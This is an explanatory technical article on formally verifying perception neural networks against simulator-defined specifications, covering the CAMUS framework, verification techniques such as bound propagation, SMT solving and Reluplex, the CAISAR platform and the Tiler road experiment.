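# Formally verifying global properties of perception networks trained on simulated data

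## What it means to prove something about every image a simulator can produce

Cars, aircraft and robots increasingly rely on neural networks to interpret camera images. A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match known answers on a set of examples. A perception network p takes an image and returns an estimate of something about the scene, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Developers usually judge p by its accuracy on images kept out of training. Formal verification instead means treating the trained network as a mathematical function and trying to prove that it meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried.

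A specification is the stated requirement that a program must meet. *Verification of Deep Learning Models*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Yang and Rinard, introduces the idea with a program f that computes square roots. The precondition is x ≥ 0. Because a computer can't be expected to return exact roots, the postcondition allows a small error: f(x) ≥ 0 and (1 − ε)x ≤ f(x)² ≤ (1 + ε)x. This specification is easy to write because everyone agrees on what a square root is, but there is no such agreed definition of a pedestrian.

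### From pixels to configurations

A small simulator draws the view from a car's single forward camera on a straight road with a pedestrian standing ahead. Its two settings are the distance d to the pedestrian, from 5 to 50 metres, and the brightness b of the daylight, from 0.2 to 0.6 on a scale that ends at 1. A choice of both settings, such as s = (20, 0.5), is a configuration. The configuration space S is the set of all allowed configurations, which here form a rectangle. The simulator is a function g that turns a configuration s into an image g(s), and the network p estimates d from that image as p(g(s)). Even in this small example, S contains infinitely many configurations, so it is impossible to test them all one by one.

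Without a simulator, nobody can state mathematically the requirement that a network detect all the pedestrians in every image that contains them, whatever the weather and the camera angle. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) explain why in *CAMUS*, the framework that opened this line of work. The requirement would have to define "every image that contains pedestrians" as a set of pixel arrays. A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades allows about 10^2466 different arrays, nearly all of which look like static, and no known formula picks out the ones that show a street with a person in it. Checking the network's answer on a given array also requires knowing where the pedestrians in it are, and a procedure that could find them in any array without mistakes would already be the perfect detector that everyone was trying to build.

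With a simulator both difficulties go away, because each image comes with the configuration behind it. The meaningful images are exactly those that g can produce from S, and the true distance is simply one of the two numbers in s. The requirement then takes the form

∀ s ∈ S: Φ(s, p(g(s)))

which reads: for every configuration s in S, the condition Φ holds between s and the network's output on the image of s. The condition can be anything that one can state about those two things. For the car it might be |p(g(s)) − d| ≤ 2, an error of at most two metres, where 2 is the tolerance ε. An engineer who worries only about pedestrians who are closer than the network reports might prefer the one-sided p(g(s)) ≤ d + 2. Yang and Rinard use nearly the same form but let g(s) be a set of images, which leaves room for sensor noise: the bound must then hold for every image in the set.

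However, "pedestrian" now means whatever g renders at that setting, so a proof covers a crouching child only if someone included crouching children in S.

### Local robustness, and three properties called global

Most work on verifying neural networks concerns a much narrower property, local robustness. Its background is the discovery of adversarial examples, alterations of an image too slight for a person to notice that nevertheless change the network's answer. For a classifier C, one given image x₀ and a radius δ, local robustness is the statement

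∀ x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ: C(x) = C(x₀)

where ‖x − x₀‖ is usually the largest change in any single pixel. The formula needs no definition of a pedestrian, which explains much of its popularity. Yang and Rinard point out what it leaves open: the answer is stable around x₀, which does not make it correct. The coverage is thin as well. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, note that such guarantees say nothing about inputs far from the known ones, and a camera on the road will deliver plenty of those.

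Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what matters in a scene. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) compared two altered copies of a handwritten digit. The brightened copy was at distance 17.16 from the original and a copy with random noise was at 16.02, so any radius large enough to include the harmless brightening also includes the noise. They replaced the ball of radius δ with a family of transformations T (shifts and changes of scale, contrast and brightness) and required that C(T(x₀)) = C(x₀) for every transformation in a chosen range. One can think of T as a very small simulator whose only scene is one photograph. The property is still local, since each photograph needs its own proof.

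The word "global" appears in this literature for at least three different things. One is robustness over all possible pixel arrays, which drops the fixed image x₀:

∀ x₁, x₂ with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ: C(x₁) = C(x₂)

Requiring that no change of size δ or less alter the label is useless if taken literally, as Boetius and Leue observe. An image that the network labels "pedestrian" can be changed into an image of an empty road in steps no larger than δ. No step may change the label, so the empty road must be labelled "pedestrian" too. The same argument applies to any two images, so only a network that gives every image the same label has the property. Workable versions let the output scores change slightly between neighbouring inputs, or add a class that the network can use to mark an input as unreliable. These versions are still hard to check. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024)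 presents a verifier that computes lower and upper limits on the smallest bound for which a classifier is globally robust. After three hours, the average gap between the limits was 1.9, against 154.7 for an earlier tool. The properties also still cover all the images that are only static.

Another kind of global property relates a network's inputs to its outputs across an entire input space, and makes most sense where each input has its own meaning. The standard case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of a prototype made of 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. These properties can be specified without a simulator. One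 is that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and Katz and colleagues proved it for 42 of the networks. The networks did no perception, because other equipment supplied the five numbers.

Some requirements on such networks compare several runs. Monotonicity is an example. If input i rises while the others stay fixed, output j must not rise:

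∀ x, x′ with x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and all other inputs equal: fⱼ(x′) ≤ fⱼ(x)

A counterexample to monotonicity is always a pair of inputs. Boetius and Leue therefore treat monotonicity, along with global robustness and limits on how fast the output may change, as hyperproperties, meaning properties of several executions of the same network. (Their monotonicity formula leaves the other inputs free, which makes it far stricter than the usual condition given here.) They check hyperproperties with existing tools by building one larger network. In it, a small hand-built network generates the pairs of inputs, two copies of the network under test process them, and another hand-built network outputs a number that is non-negative exactly when the condition holds. The tools then only need to check an ordinary property, that the larger network's output is never negative. In the 2026 verification competition, four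 tools found a counterexample for every one of the 50 monotonicity questions about ACAS Xu networks.

For a camera network, monotonicity in the brightness of pixel 417 would be of no interest to anybody. What one wants is correctness over the images that the simulator generates, the third use of "global" and the subject of the following sections:

∀ s ∈ S: |p(g(s)) − d| ≤ ε

Because s contains the truth, a single run of the network can expose an error. The composite function p(g(·)) also has few inputs, each with a plain meaning, which makes it roughly comparable to ACAS Xu. Correctness in this sense does not imply robustness over pixels, and robustness does not imply correctness. For example, a network that always answers "20 metres" is perfectly robust but mostly wrong. Even if a network is right on every image in g(S), it may still fail when one pixel changes, if g never produces the altered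 image.

### Sets of images and probabilities of images

A property proved with ∀ must hold in every case, however rare. A pedestrian five metres away in the dimmest light counts as much as one at thirty metres on an ordinary afternoon, even if the first situation comes up once in ten million frames. People who work with simulators often attach a probability distribution to S and sample from it to produce training data. A proof described as covering "the whole distribution" strictly covers its support, roughly the set of configurations near which the distribution places any probability at all, so the result is the same for any two distributions with the same support.

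A proof still holds if the probabilities of the configurations change. If the car moves to a city with darker winters, the statement stays true as long as the new conditions lie inside S. A counterexample, however, gives almost no information about risk. If p and g both vary continuously with s, configurations close enough to a failing one also fail, so failures have positive probability under any distribution whose support includes that configuration. The verdict is "false" whether that probability is one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

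*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the probabilities. It describes the meaningful inputs with a probabilistic program, which is code that generates them at random, and gives a "probably approximately correct" guarantee that, with high confidence, the failure rate is below some figure. This guarantee is based on samples and permits rare failures. Katz and colleagues want a stronger one for ACAS Xu because the 1.5 million simulated encounters run in earlier certification work leave infinitely many untested encounters between any two tested ones.

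### How a verifier works

A verifier looks for a violation and tries to show that none exists. The activation function, a simple non-linear step that the network applies after each weighted sum, makes this hard. Most networks that researchers verify use the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(ẑ) = max(0, ẑ).

One neuron is enough to show the main techniques. In this example, the pedestrian's distance is fixed and the camera image has only two pixels, x₁ on the road surface and x₂ on the pedestrian's dark coat. Both depend on the daylight level b, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, with x₁ = b and x₂ = b − 0.1. The neuron computes ẑ = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.4 and outputs z = max(0, ẑ). The output must satisfy z ≤ 1 for every b in this range.

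Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, uses only the range of each pixel, x₁ in [0.2, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.5], and ignores how the simulator generated them. The sum ẑ = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.4 is largest when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, which gives 2(0.6) − 3(0.1) + 0.4 = 1.3, and smallest in the opposite case, which gives 2(0.2) − 3(0.5) + 0.4 = −0.7. After the ReLU, the output lies in [0, 1.3]. This bound is too loose to prove z ≤ 1, even though the requirement is true. Reaching 1.3 would take a bright road and a nearly black coat in the same image, which this simulator never produces. Writing both pixels in terms of b gives ẑ = 2b − 3(b − 0.1) + 0.4 = 0.7 − b, so the output stays between 0.1 and 0.5. The interval [0, 1.3] is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains all the possible outputs along with many impossible ones.

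Splitting S into smaller cells often fixes this. Here we can halve the range of b and repeat the calculation on each cell. For b in [0.2, 0.4] the sum lies in [−0.1, 0.9], and for b in [0.4, 0.6] it lies in [−0.3, 0.7]. Both upper bounds are below 1 and the two cells cover all of S, so the requirement is proved. A real verifier repeats this thousands of times, splitting further wherever the bounds are still too loose.

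More refined tools carry linear expressions through the network instead of bare numbers. In the example, they would keep ẑ = 0.7 − b and need no splitting. They still lose precision at any ReLU whose input may be negative or positive. With the bounds −0.7 and 1.3 from the interval calculation, the standard linear relaxation confines the output to the triangle defined by z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, and z ≤ 0.65(ẑ + 0.7). At ẑ = 0.3 the true output is 0.3, but the triangle allows any value from 0.3 to 0.65. This slack accumulates from layer to layer.

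A mixed-integer program removes the slack. It adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and the constraints z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ 1.3a and z ≤ ẑ + 0.7(1 − a). When a = 1, the constraints force z = ẑ, and when a = 0, they force z = 0, so together they reproduce the ReLU exactly. An optimiser then searches for the largest possible z over both values of a. The program needs one such variable for every neuron whose input could be positive or negative.

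Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers encode the claim that some allowed input violates the requirement as a formula, then search for values that satisfy it. If they can show that no such values exist, the requirement holds. A naive solver considers both states of every ReLU, which gives 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, temporarily allows violations of the ReLU equations, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after several repairs have failed. It needed 52,080 splits in total to check one property on 42 networks. On eight simple test queries, the general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 found no answer within four hours each, while Reluplex took at most 93 seconds per query.

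### Verdicts, guarantees and limits

A verifier run ends in one of three ways. The tool proves the property, returns a counterexample, or stops without deciding the property because time ran out or its bounds were too loose. For the car, a counterexample would be a distance and a brightness whose image makes the estimate wrong by more than ε. An undecided property may well be true, as the first interval calculation above showed. In the literature, "unsat" means proved and "sat" means violated, because the solver's formula describes a violation.

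A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic and the triangle relaxation are sound but incomplete when used alone. Mixed-integer programs and Reluplex are complete in principle. A safety argument requires soundness but not completeness, because an incomplete verifier only leaves some properties undecided, while an unsound one can certify a dangerous network.

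Soundness is also easier to obtain on paper than in software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on an annual contest that awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and a newcomer with a bug in its output code gave 955. Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verification methods reason about exact real numbers while the network runs in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on a case very close to the boundary can depend on the details of the machine.

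Exact verification is also computationally hard. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in earlier proofs and showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one set of linear conditions and produces an output that satisfies another. Finding a violation is a problem of this form. The problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and a single output, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Sälzer and Lange trace the difficulty to determining which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once those are fixed, the rest is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

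Verification tools often do better in practice than their worst cases suggest. In the 2026 competition, the strongest verifier, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with splitting, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of about two minutes each, including one that took Reluplex about 50 hours in 2017. The largest network had 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about it by proof, but they concerned only changes to the pixels of given images.

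Verifying p(g(s)) is hard partly because of the network's size and partly because the proof must also cover the simulator. A verifier can bound the operations it has rules for, such as weighted sums, ReLUs and a growing list of others. But a renderer also determines which surfaces hide others and divides by distance, and its output changes abruptly where an object's edge crosses a pixel. Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that someone would have to describe at least part of g in logical form, and left that for later work.

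## A first framework and its proof on tiny images: CAMUS

The requirement ∀ s ∈ S: Φ(s, p(g(s))) comes from CAMUS, short for Certifying Autonomous deep Models Using Simulators. Girard-Satabin and colleagues at the French research organisations CEA List and Inria posted the framework as a preprint in 2019 and presented it with its first results at the ECAI conference in 2020. Since Φ can be almost any condition, they also had to work out which conditions to require of a system that must both see a scene and act on it.

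### Splitting perception from reasoning

Girard-Satabin and colleagues divide a network f, which might turn a camera image into a driving command, into a perception part p and a reasoning part r, so that f(x) = r(p(x)). The perception part takes the image x and returns s′, an estimate of the configuration that produced it, and the reasoning part turns s′ into the command. Without this division, a developer could still require f(g(s)) to be a safe command in every situation s. But the developer couldn't tell from a violation whether f had failed to detect a pedestrian or had detected one and selected the wrong manoeuvre, and any change in traffic law would invalidate the whole proof.

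The property to verify for p is that it extracts enough information from the image, and the property for r is that its commands obey a specification, such as a national highway code. The proof about p is likely to need more computation, because p has thousands of pixels as inputs, while r has far fewer inputs, each with a plain meaning, much like those of the ACAS Xu networks. A manufacturer that sells the same car in France and Britain could verify p once, then verify r against each country's highway code.

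The split runs against a trend towards training one network end to end, from pixels to steering. Many developers do this because it often works better than designing the two parts separately. The CAMUS paper concedes that a split might look like a step backwards, but defends it by analogy with critical software, where coding rules forbid unbounded loops and function references. Such rules limit what programmers can write but make the code easier to check.

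The two proofs fit together only if r can cope with the errors that the proof about p allows. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention this in passing, but it is easy to make precise. If p is always within ε of the truth, then r may receive any s′ in that range, so the property to prove about r is

∀ s ∈ S, ∀ s′ with ‖s′ − s‖ ≤ ε: Ψ(s, r(s′))

where Ψ means that the command is acceptable in the true situation s. For example, suppose the car must brake whenever a pedestrian is within 20 metres, and p can be wrong by 2 metres. A reasoning part that brakes at reported distances up to 20 metres fails when the true distance is 19 and p reports 21. One that brakes at reported distances up to 22 metres is safe. The second proof therefore depends on the tolerance in the first, and anyone who later loosens ε for p has to verify r again.

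### How much of the configuration to recover

The strictest demand on p is that it recover the whole configuration exactly:

∀ s ∈ S: p(g(s)) = s

In other words, p∘g is the identity, and the network undoes whatever the simulator did. A network that outputs real numbers will almost never hit them exactly, so CAMUS relaxes the demand to a tolerance:

∀ s ∈ S: ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

The choice of norm determines how errors in different parameters are weighed against each other. A configuration may combine a distance in metres, a brightness between 0 and 1, and a number of pedestrians. With a single unweighted ε, overlooking one pedestrian counts the same as misjudging a distance by one metre. A separate tolerance for each parameter avoids this. The car example in the previous section has this form, with a bound of 2 metres on the distance alone.

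A simulator may have parameters that don't matter, such as those for image noise or the decoration on buildings. A network that had to recover them would waste capacity. Worse, a verifier would report every misjudged decoration as a counterexample. Girard-Satabin and colleagues allow p to return only the relevant parameters, such as the number of pedestrians and their positions. If π(s) is the relevant part of s, the requirement becomes ‖π(s) − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε.

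This also makes it possible to use several simulators with different settings. One program might store a pedestrian's position relative to the car and another might store map coordinates. For each simulator gᵢ, with its own configuration space Sᵢ, a developer writes a conversion πᵢ from the full settings to a shared list of relevant ones. A single network p then has to satisfy

∀ i, ∀ s ∈ Sᵢ: ‖πᵢ(s) − p(gᵢ(s))‖ ≤ ε

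The proof then covers the images from all the simulators. The CAMUS paper acknowledges that how much this helps with real cameras depends on how realistic and varied the images are.

### When one image has several explanations

Girard-Satabin and colleagues don't require g to be surjective or injective. A surjective simulator can produce every possible pixel array, so a proof would cover all of them. They reject this condition because most pixel arrays are noise, and nobody can describe the plausible ones well enough to require that g produce exactly those. An injective simulator never produces the same image from two different configurations, so each image would have exactly one correct answer. They state that the property with a tolerance doesn't need this condition.

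That statement is true only within limits. Suppose g(s₁) = g(s₂) for two different configurations. The network sees one image and gives one answer, which can't equal both s₁ and s₂, so no network satisfies the exact property, however well trained. With a tolerance, the one answer must lie within ε of both configurations, and the triangle inequality gives

‖s₁ − s₂‖ ≤ ‖s₁ − p(g(s₁))‖ + ‖p(g(s₂)) − s₂‖ ≤ 2ε

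Configurations that share an image must therefore lie within 2ε of each other.

In an ordinary street scene, a parked van could completely hide a pedestrian who stands between 12 and 20 metres away. The image is the same for every position in that range. The best possible answer is 16 metres, which can be wrong by 4, so no network can meet the two-sided requirement with ε = 2. A verifier would correctly return a counterexample, and the developer might spend weeks retraining a network that has nothing wrong with it. The one-sided requirement p(g(s)) ≤ d + 2 is still achievable, since any answer up to 14 metres satisfies it.

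Dropping irrelevant parameters helps when only those differ between the configurations. An exact solution exists if and only if configurations with the same image also agree on π(s), which is weaker than injectivity but still constrains the simulator. The hidden pedestrian violates this condition because the distance is relevant. The developer then has to remove such scenes from S or restrict the requirement to visible pedestrians, which requires defining "visible".

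Even a simple simulator can fail to be injective. The one in the CAMUS experiment is a Python script that takes the number and locations of obstacles and draws them as white pixels. If it reads the locations as an ordered list, then "3, 8" and "8, 3" are different configurations with the same image. The difference is harmless, but it means p(g(s)) = s cannot hold for both configurations.

### From a network file to a logical formula

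Girard-Satabin and colleagues also wrote a translator, ONNX2SMT, so that existing solvers could work on trained networks. It takes a network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that stores the network as a graph of operations, and produces a formula in SMT-LIB, the standard language of SMT solvers. SMT-LIB has no construct for an array of numbers like an image, so the translator creates a separate variable for every pixel, weight and intermediate result. It supports common operations such as addition, multiplication, max pooling and two-dimensional convolution. Its intermediate representation removes differences between files from PyTorch and TensorFlow, two popular neural network libraries.

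The paper prints a fragment of one such formula. The automatic part declares each weight as a real number and then sets it equal to a fraction, such as −5585077/33554432, or about −0.166. The denominator is 2^25, so the fraction can reproduce the binary number in the file without rounding. Further lines describe each layer's calculations.

The authors wrote the rest by hand. It takes three kinds of statement to express "an obstacle in the danger zone always triggers an alarm":

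- Every pixel equals 0 or 1.
- At least one pixel in the danger zone equals 1.
- One of the network's two output scores is greater than the other.

The last statement must be the opposite of what the authors want to prove, since the formula has to describe a violation: an image with an obstacle in the zone for which the "no obstacle" score is higher. UNSAT then means that no such image exists. (A tie between the two scores would not count as a failure in this formula, because the inequality is strict.)

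In the ECAI version, the line requires output 0 to be greater than output 1, and the comment beside it reads "output for detected obstacle always higher than for no obstacle". Taken literally, the comment makes output 0 the obstacle score, so the line asserts the desired property itself. UNSAT would then mean that no image with an obstacle in the zone triggers an alarm. In the preprint, Girard-Satabin and colleagues write the same condition as output 1 less than output 0 and label it "Negation". Output 1 must therefore be the obstacle score, and UNSAT has the meaning they give it.

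The solver can't catch this kind of mistake, because the formula doesn't encode what 0 and 1 stand for. It would return UNSAT for a perfect network under one convention and for a network that misses every obstacle under the other. Contradictory annotations are just as dangerous. If a typing error required some pixel to be both 0 and 1, no image would satisfy the formula, and UNSAT would look like a successful proof. Two quick checks catch most such errors. Deleting the last line should make the formula satisfiable, and running a few ordinary images through the network should show which output rises when an obstacle appears.

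The formula in the fragment also has two output nodes, although the text describes a network with one. Its weights are numbered up to 80, which fits an image of 9 by 9 pixels, larger than any for which the paper reports a result. The brackets in the sample calculation multiply each pixel by a sum that contains the next pixel, whereas a normal layer would add up separate products. The bracketing is probably a mistake in the printed excerpt, since a formula that got the network's arithmetic wrong would be unlikely to yield proofs at all. Still, it would be sensible to compare the formula's outputs with the network's on a few images.

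### Obstacles on a small grid

The experiment applies this method to black-and-white images of N × N pixels, in which each white pixel is an obstacle and the bottom half of the image is the danger zone. The network should output "change direction" if the danger zone contains at least one obstacle and "no change" otherwise. It has two hidden layers, with half and a quarter as many neurons as the image has pixels. For N = 7, this gives 24 and 12 neurons if the fractions are rounded down, and about 1,500 weights. This is small even compared with the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each.

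For N = 3, Girard-Satabin and colleagues used 461 images for training and 51 for testing. For N = 5 and N = 7, they used 500 for each. Then they gave the formulas to four general-purpose solvers, z3, CVC4, Yices and COLIBRI, with a one-hour time limit. The table below combines their figures with two independent counts of the possible images.

| | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible images, as printed | 512 | 2,672 | 19,650 |
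| Images with at most three obstacles | 130 | 2,626 | 19,650 |
| All black-and-white images | 512 | 33,554,432 | about 5.6 × 10^14 |
| z3 | 0.04 s | 30.2 s | 434 s |
| CVC4 | 0.08 s | 61.2 s | over 1 hour |
| Yices | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| COLIBRI | "unknown" | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

In every completed run, and for all three image sizes, z3 proved that the network never misses an obstacle in the danger zone. For N = 3, the proof adds nothing to testing, because the training and test sets (461 and 51 images) together already contained all 512 possible images. For N = 5 and N = 7, most of the possible images appeared in neither set. The paper takes the proofs as a sign of interesting generalisation.

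However, the paper reports results for only one of the two properties it sets out. The other is that the network never raises an alarm when the danger zone is empty. Without it, the proof doesn't exclude a network that answers "change direction" to every image, so the paper's statement that the network is "proven always correct" goes too far. Such a network could even look good in testing. The paper doesn't specify whether the danger zone, the bottom half of the 7 × 7 grid, includes the middle row. Of the 19,650 images with at most three obstacles, the network would be right on 92% if it does and 81% if it doesn't.

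The experiment also bypasses the central idea of the framework. The network outputs a decision rather than a configuration, so the experiment never compares p(g(s)) with s. The formula replaces the simulator g with a statement about pixels, which is possible here because an obstacle is a white pixel and the set of possible images can be described in one line. Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple problem doesn't need the split between perception and reasoning; their experiment tested only the translator and the solvers.

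### How many images did the proof cover?

The printed total for N = 7 is exactly the number of images with at most three obstacles:

1 + 49 + 1,176 + 18,424 = 19,650

The terms count the ways to place zero, one, two and three obstacles on 49 pixels. The same count for N = 5 is 1 + 25 + 300 + 2,300 = 2,626, so the printed 2,672 is probably a slip. For N = 3 the count would be 130. The paper gives 512 (2^9), the number of all black-and-white images of that size, so that column evidently follows a different rule from the other two.

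If the proof for N = 7 covered only 19,650 images, the solver was unnecessary. One pass through the network takes about 1,500 multiplications, so running it on every image takes about 29 million. At ten billion multiplications per second, a plausible rate for an ordinary computer, this would take about three milliseconds, while z3 took more than seven minutes. Running every image is also a proof, since the set is finite. It would be a better proof than the solver's, because it uses the same finite-precision arithmetic as the deployed network and would settle both properties at once.

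The formula probably covers far more images. In the printed fragment, the only restriction on them is that each pixel equals 0 or 1, and the text describes the set of simulated images in the same way. Unless the omitted lines limit the number of obstacles, the proof for N = 7 covers all 2^49 images, about 560 trillion. That includes the whole smaller set and is almost 30 billion times as many images as the paper reports. Enumerating them at the same speed would take more than two and a half years, or about a day on a graphics processor a thousand times faster.

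Even on this reading, enumeration is faster than z3 for N = 5. There are about 33.6 million images and a pass through the network takes some 400 multiplications, so enumeration would take just over a second, compared with 30 seconds for z3. Solving becomes faster somewhere between 25 and 49 pixels, because enumeration time is proportional to the number of images and solving time is not. From N = 5 to N = 7, the number of black-and-white images grows by a factor of nearly 17 million, but z3's runtime grows by a factor of only 14. If the proofs covered at most three obstacles, the number of images would grow by a factor of only 7.5, and z3 would become even slower relative to enumeration. Whether these runtimes are encouraging therefore depends on a constraint that the paper never makes clear.

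The larger set also makes the generalisation more interesting, though perhaps less than one would expect from 560 trillion images. If the training images had at most three obstacles, as the printed totals imply, the proof extends to images with dozens. Many of those are easy, because the network essentially has to add up the pixels in the danger zone and raise an alarm if the sum isn't zero, and more obstacles in the zone make the sum larger. The hard images have one obstacle in the zone and a crowded upper half, where many small negative weights could together suppress the alarm. A solver that covers all 2^49 images has to rule this out, whereas sampling images with at most three obstacles would never produce such a case.

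A solver is therefore worth using when there are too many configurations to run them all, and it becomes necessary when a parameter is continuous, like the distance to a pedestrian. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write that their framework can handle continuous data, but they left experiments with realistic simulators for later.

### The thesis and the CAISAR platform

The project's web page, LRI's *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, lists the same three image sizes and describes work on larger images as in progress. In the ECAI paper, Girard-Satabin and colleagues suggested that the simulator could be included in the formula by combining a language for describing scenes with one for modelling simulators. They expected this to be difficult because the description has to be detailed enough for the solver to exploit the simulator's workings. They also proposed dividing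 configurations into "safe" regions, where perception is guaranteed to be correct, and "unsafe" ones, where it may fail.

Girard-Satabin defended a doctoral thesis on this work, *Verification and validation of Machine Learning techniques* (2021), at Université Paris-Saclay. The thesis gives three reasons why neural networks are hard to verify: their inputs have no formal specification, their piecewise linear structure leads to a combinatorial explosion, and tools lack a common representation. CAMUS addresses the missing specification. To address the explosion, *DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) divides a network's input space into convex regions on which the network is linear. Verifying the network on one region is much simpler, and several computers can work on different regions at the same time. A prototype called ISAIEH combines the encoding and verification.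 The thesis abstract presents CAMUS as a theoretical framework and mentions no larger simulator.

CEA List has since developed CAISAR, an open-source platform that first appeared in July 2022. Users write a property once, in a language derived from the program verification system Why3, and CAISAR translates it for a range of verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. *The CAISAR Platform*, by Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), explains that such a language is needed because the usual format for verification questions, VNN-LIB, restricts users to simple linear conditions on the inputs and outputs of one network. VNN-LIB cannot express feeding the output of one network into another, which p(g(s)) requires.

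CAISAR gets around this by merging a formula's networks and arithmetic into a single network, which it passes to an ordinary verifier. The formula can therefore apply one network to the output of another, so it can include a simulator that is itself a network. For the car example, the merged network would take the distance d and the brightness b, compute the image g(s), pass it to p, and subtract d from the result. The verifier would then have to show that the output stays between −2 and 2.

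The obstacle simulator could be written this way. For one obstacle at position c on a grid with numbered pixels, pixel k is max(0, 1 − |c − k|), which a few ReLUs can compute. When c is a whole number, the formula makes one pixel white and the rest black. A verifier that treats c as a real number would also cover positions between two pixels, which produce grey images that the Python script never draws. The proof would still be sound, but the network would have to satisfy the property on these grey images too, which is more than necessary.

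A realistic renderer is harder to translate because its code branches constantly, for example on which of two objects is in front. ONNX has an "if" operation, but few verifiers support it, so Alberti and colleagues restrict the translation to simple arithmetic. Someone would therefore have to rewrite the renderer as a network by hand or train a network to imitate it.

CAISAR also addresses the problem that the mislabelled comment illustrates. Alberti and colleagues call it the embedding gap, the difference between the specification that people write and the one that the tool checks. For example, the ACAS Xu networks take rescaled inputs, so the specifications given to verifiers contain rescaled numbers instead of feet and radians. With CAISAR, engineers can keep the original units and include the rescaling in the specification, but some verifiers then perform worse. The verifier PyRAT proved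 one ACAS Xu property in 13 seconds in the rescaled form, but ran out of time after about four minutes when the rescaling was part of the problem. With the original units, the Python version of another verifier, Marabou, reported counterexamples to three properties that should have none.

Properties involving two networks were even harder to verify. One test fed the output of one network into a second and required the final classification to stay correct under small changes to given inputs. Within an hour, one verifier rejected the property and two timed out. Another test required two networks to agree within 0.125 for all inputs in a five-dimensional box, and every verifier timed out. Of these tests, this one is the closest in form to a global property over S.

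CAISAR, which is written in OCaml, gained support for composing networks in version 2.0 in June 2024, according to the release notes in OCaml's software index (*package caisar*, 2025). Version 5.0, released in December 2025, added global robustness over a whole input domain, which concerns the stability of a network's answers rather than their correctness. In January, Ardouin, Alberti and Girard-Satabin (2026) presented work on hyperproperties, which are also a different kind of requirement from correctness, in *La confiance avec le contrôle*. The index lists 6.0 as the current release. The notes up to version 5.0 mention neither a simulator nor the scene description language that the CAMUS paper proposed.

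## Covering a continuous scene with small cells: the Tiler road experiment

The CAMUS experiment covered a finite set of images, but most real scenes vary continuously. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) proved an error bound for a network that estimates a camera's position above a road. The bound holds for every position in a continuous range. Their algorithm, Tiler, divides that range into small cells and proves a separate bound for each one.

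### What the proof has to cover

Yang and Rinard call S the state space and g, which may return a set of images, the observation process. A ground-truth function λ picks out the quantity that the network should report, so for the road λ(s) is the camera's offset or its angle. The feasible inputs are the images that at least one configuration can produce:

X̃ = {x : x ∈ g(s) for some s ∈ S}

Tiler never has to describe this set in terms of pixels, because it works from S, which is a simple rectangle.

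The definition of the error on a feasible image x allows for images with more than one explanation:

e(x) = max |p(x) − λ(s)| over all s ∈ S with x ∈ g(s)

The goal is to show that e(x) ≤ ε for every feasible x, which is the CAMUS tolerance property for one quantity at a time.

### The five steps of Tiler

1. Divide S into cells Sᵢ that together cover it. (Yang and Rinard call them tiles.)
2. For each cell, find an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] that contains the true value for every configuration in the cell.
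3. Find a box Bᵢ that contains every image from the cell. For the road, this is a lowest and a highest brightness for each pixel.
4. Use a solver to find an interval [l′ᵢ, u′ᵢ] that contains the network's output on everything in Bᵢ.
5. Compute eᵢ = max(u′ᵢ − lᵢ, uᵢ − l′ᵢ), the bound for the cell. The largest eᵢ is the global bound.

For example, suppose a cell covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1, and the solver finds outputs between 9.2 and 11.0 on its box. The network can overestimate the offset by at most 11.0 − 10.0 = 1.0 and underestimate it by at most 10.1 − 9.2 = 0.9, so eᵢ = 1.0. This proves that the error stays within a tolerance of 2 throughout the cell. For a tolerance of 0.5, the cell stays undecided because the output 11.0 may come from a pixel array in the box that the camera never produces.

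Every configuration lies in some cell i, whether or not it has been rendered. Its true value is in that cell's first interval, and its image is in the cell's box, so the network's output is in the second interval. Values in these two intervals differ by at most eᵢ, so the largest eᵢ is a global bound on the network's error.

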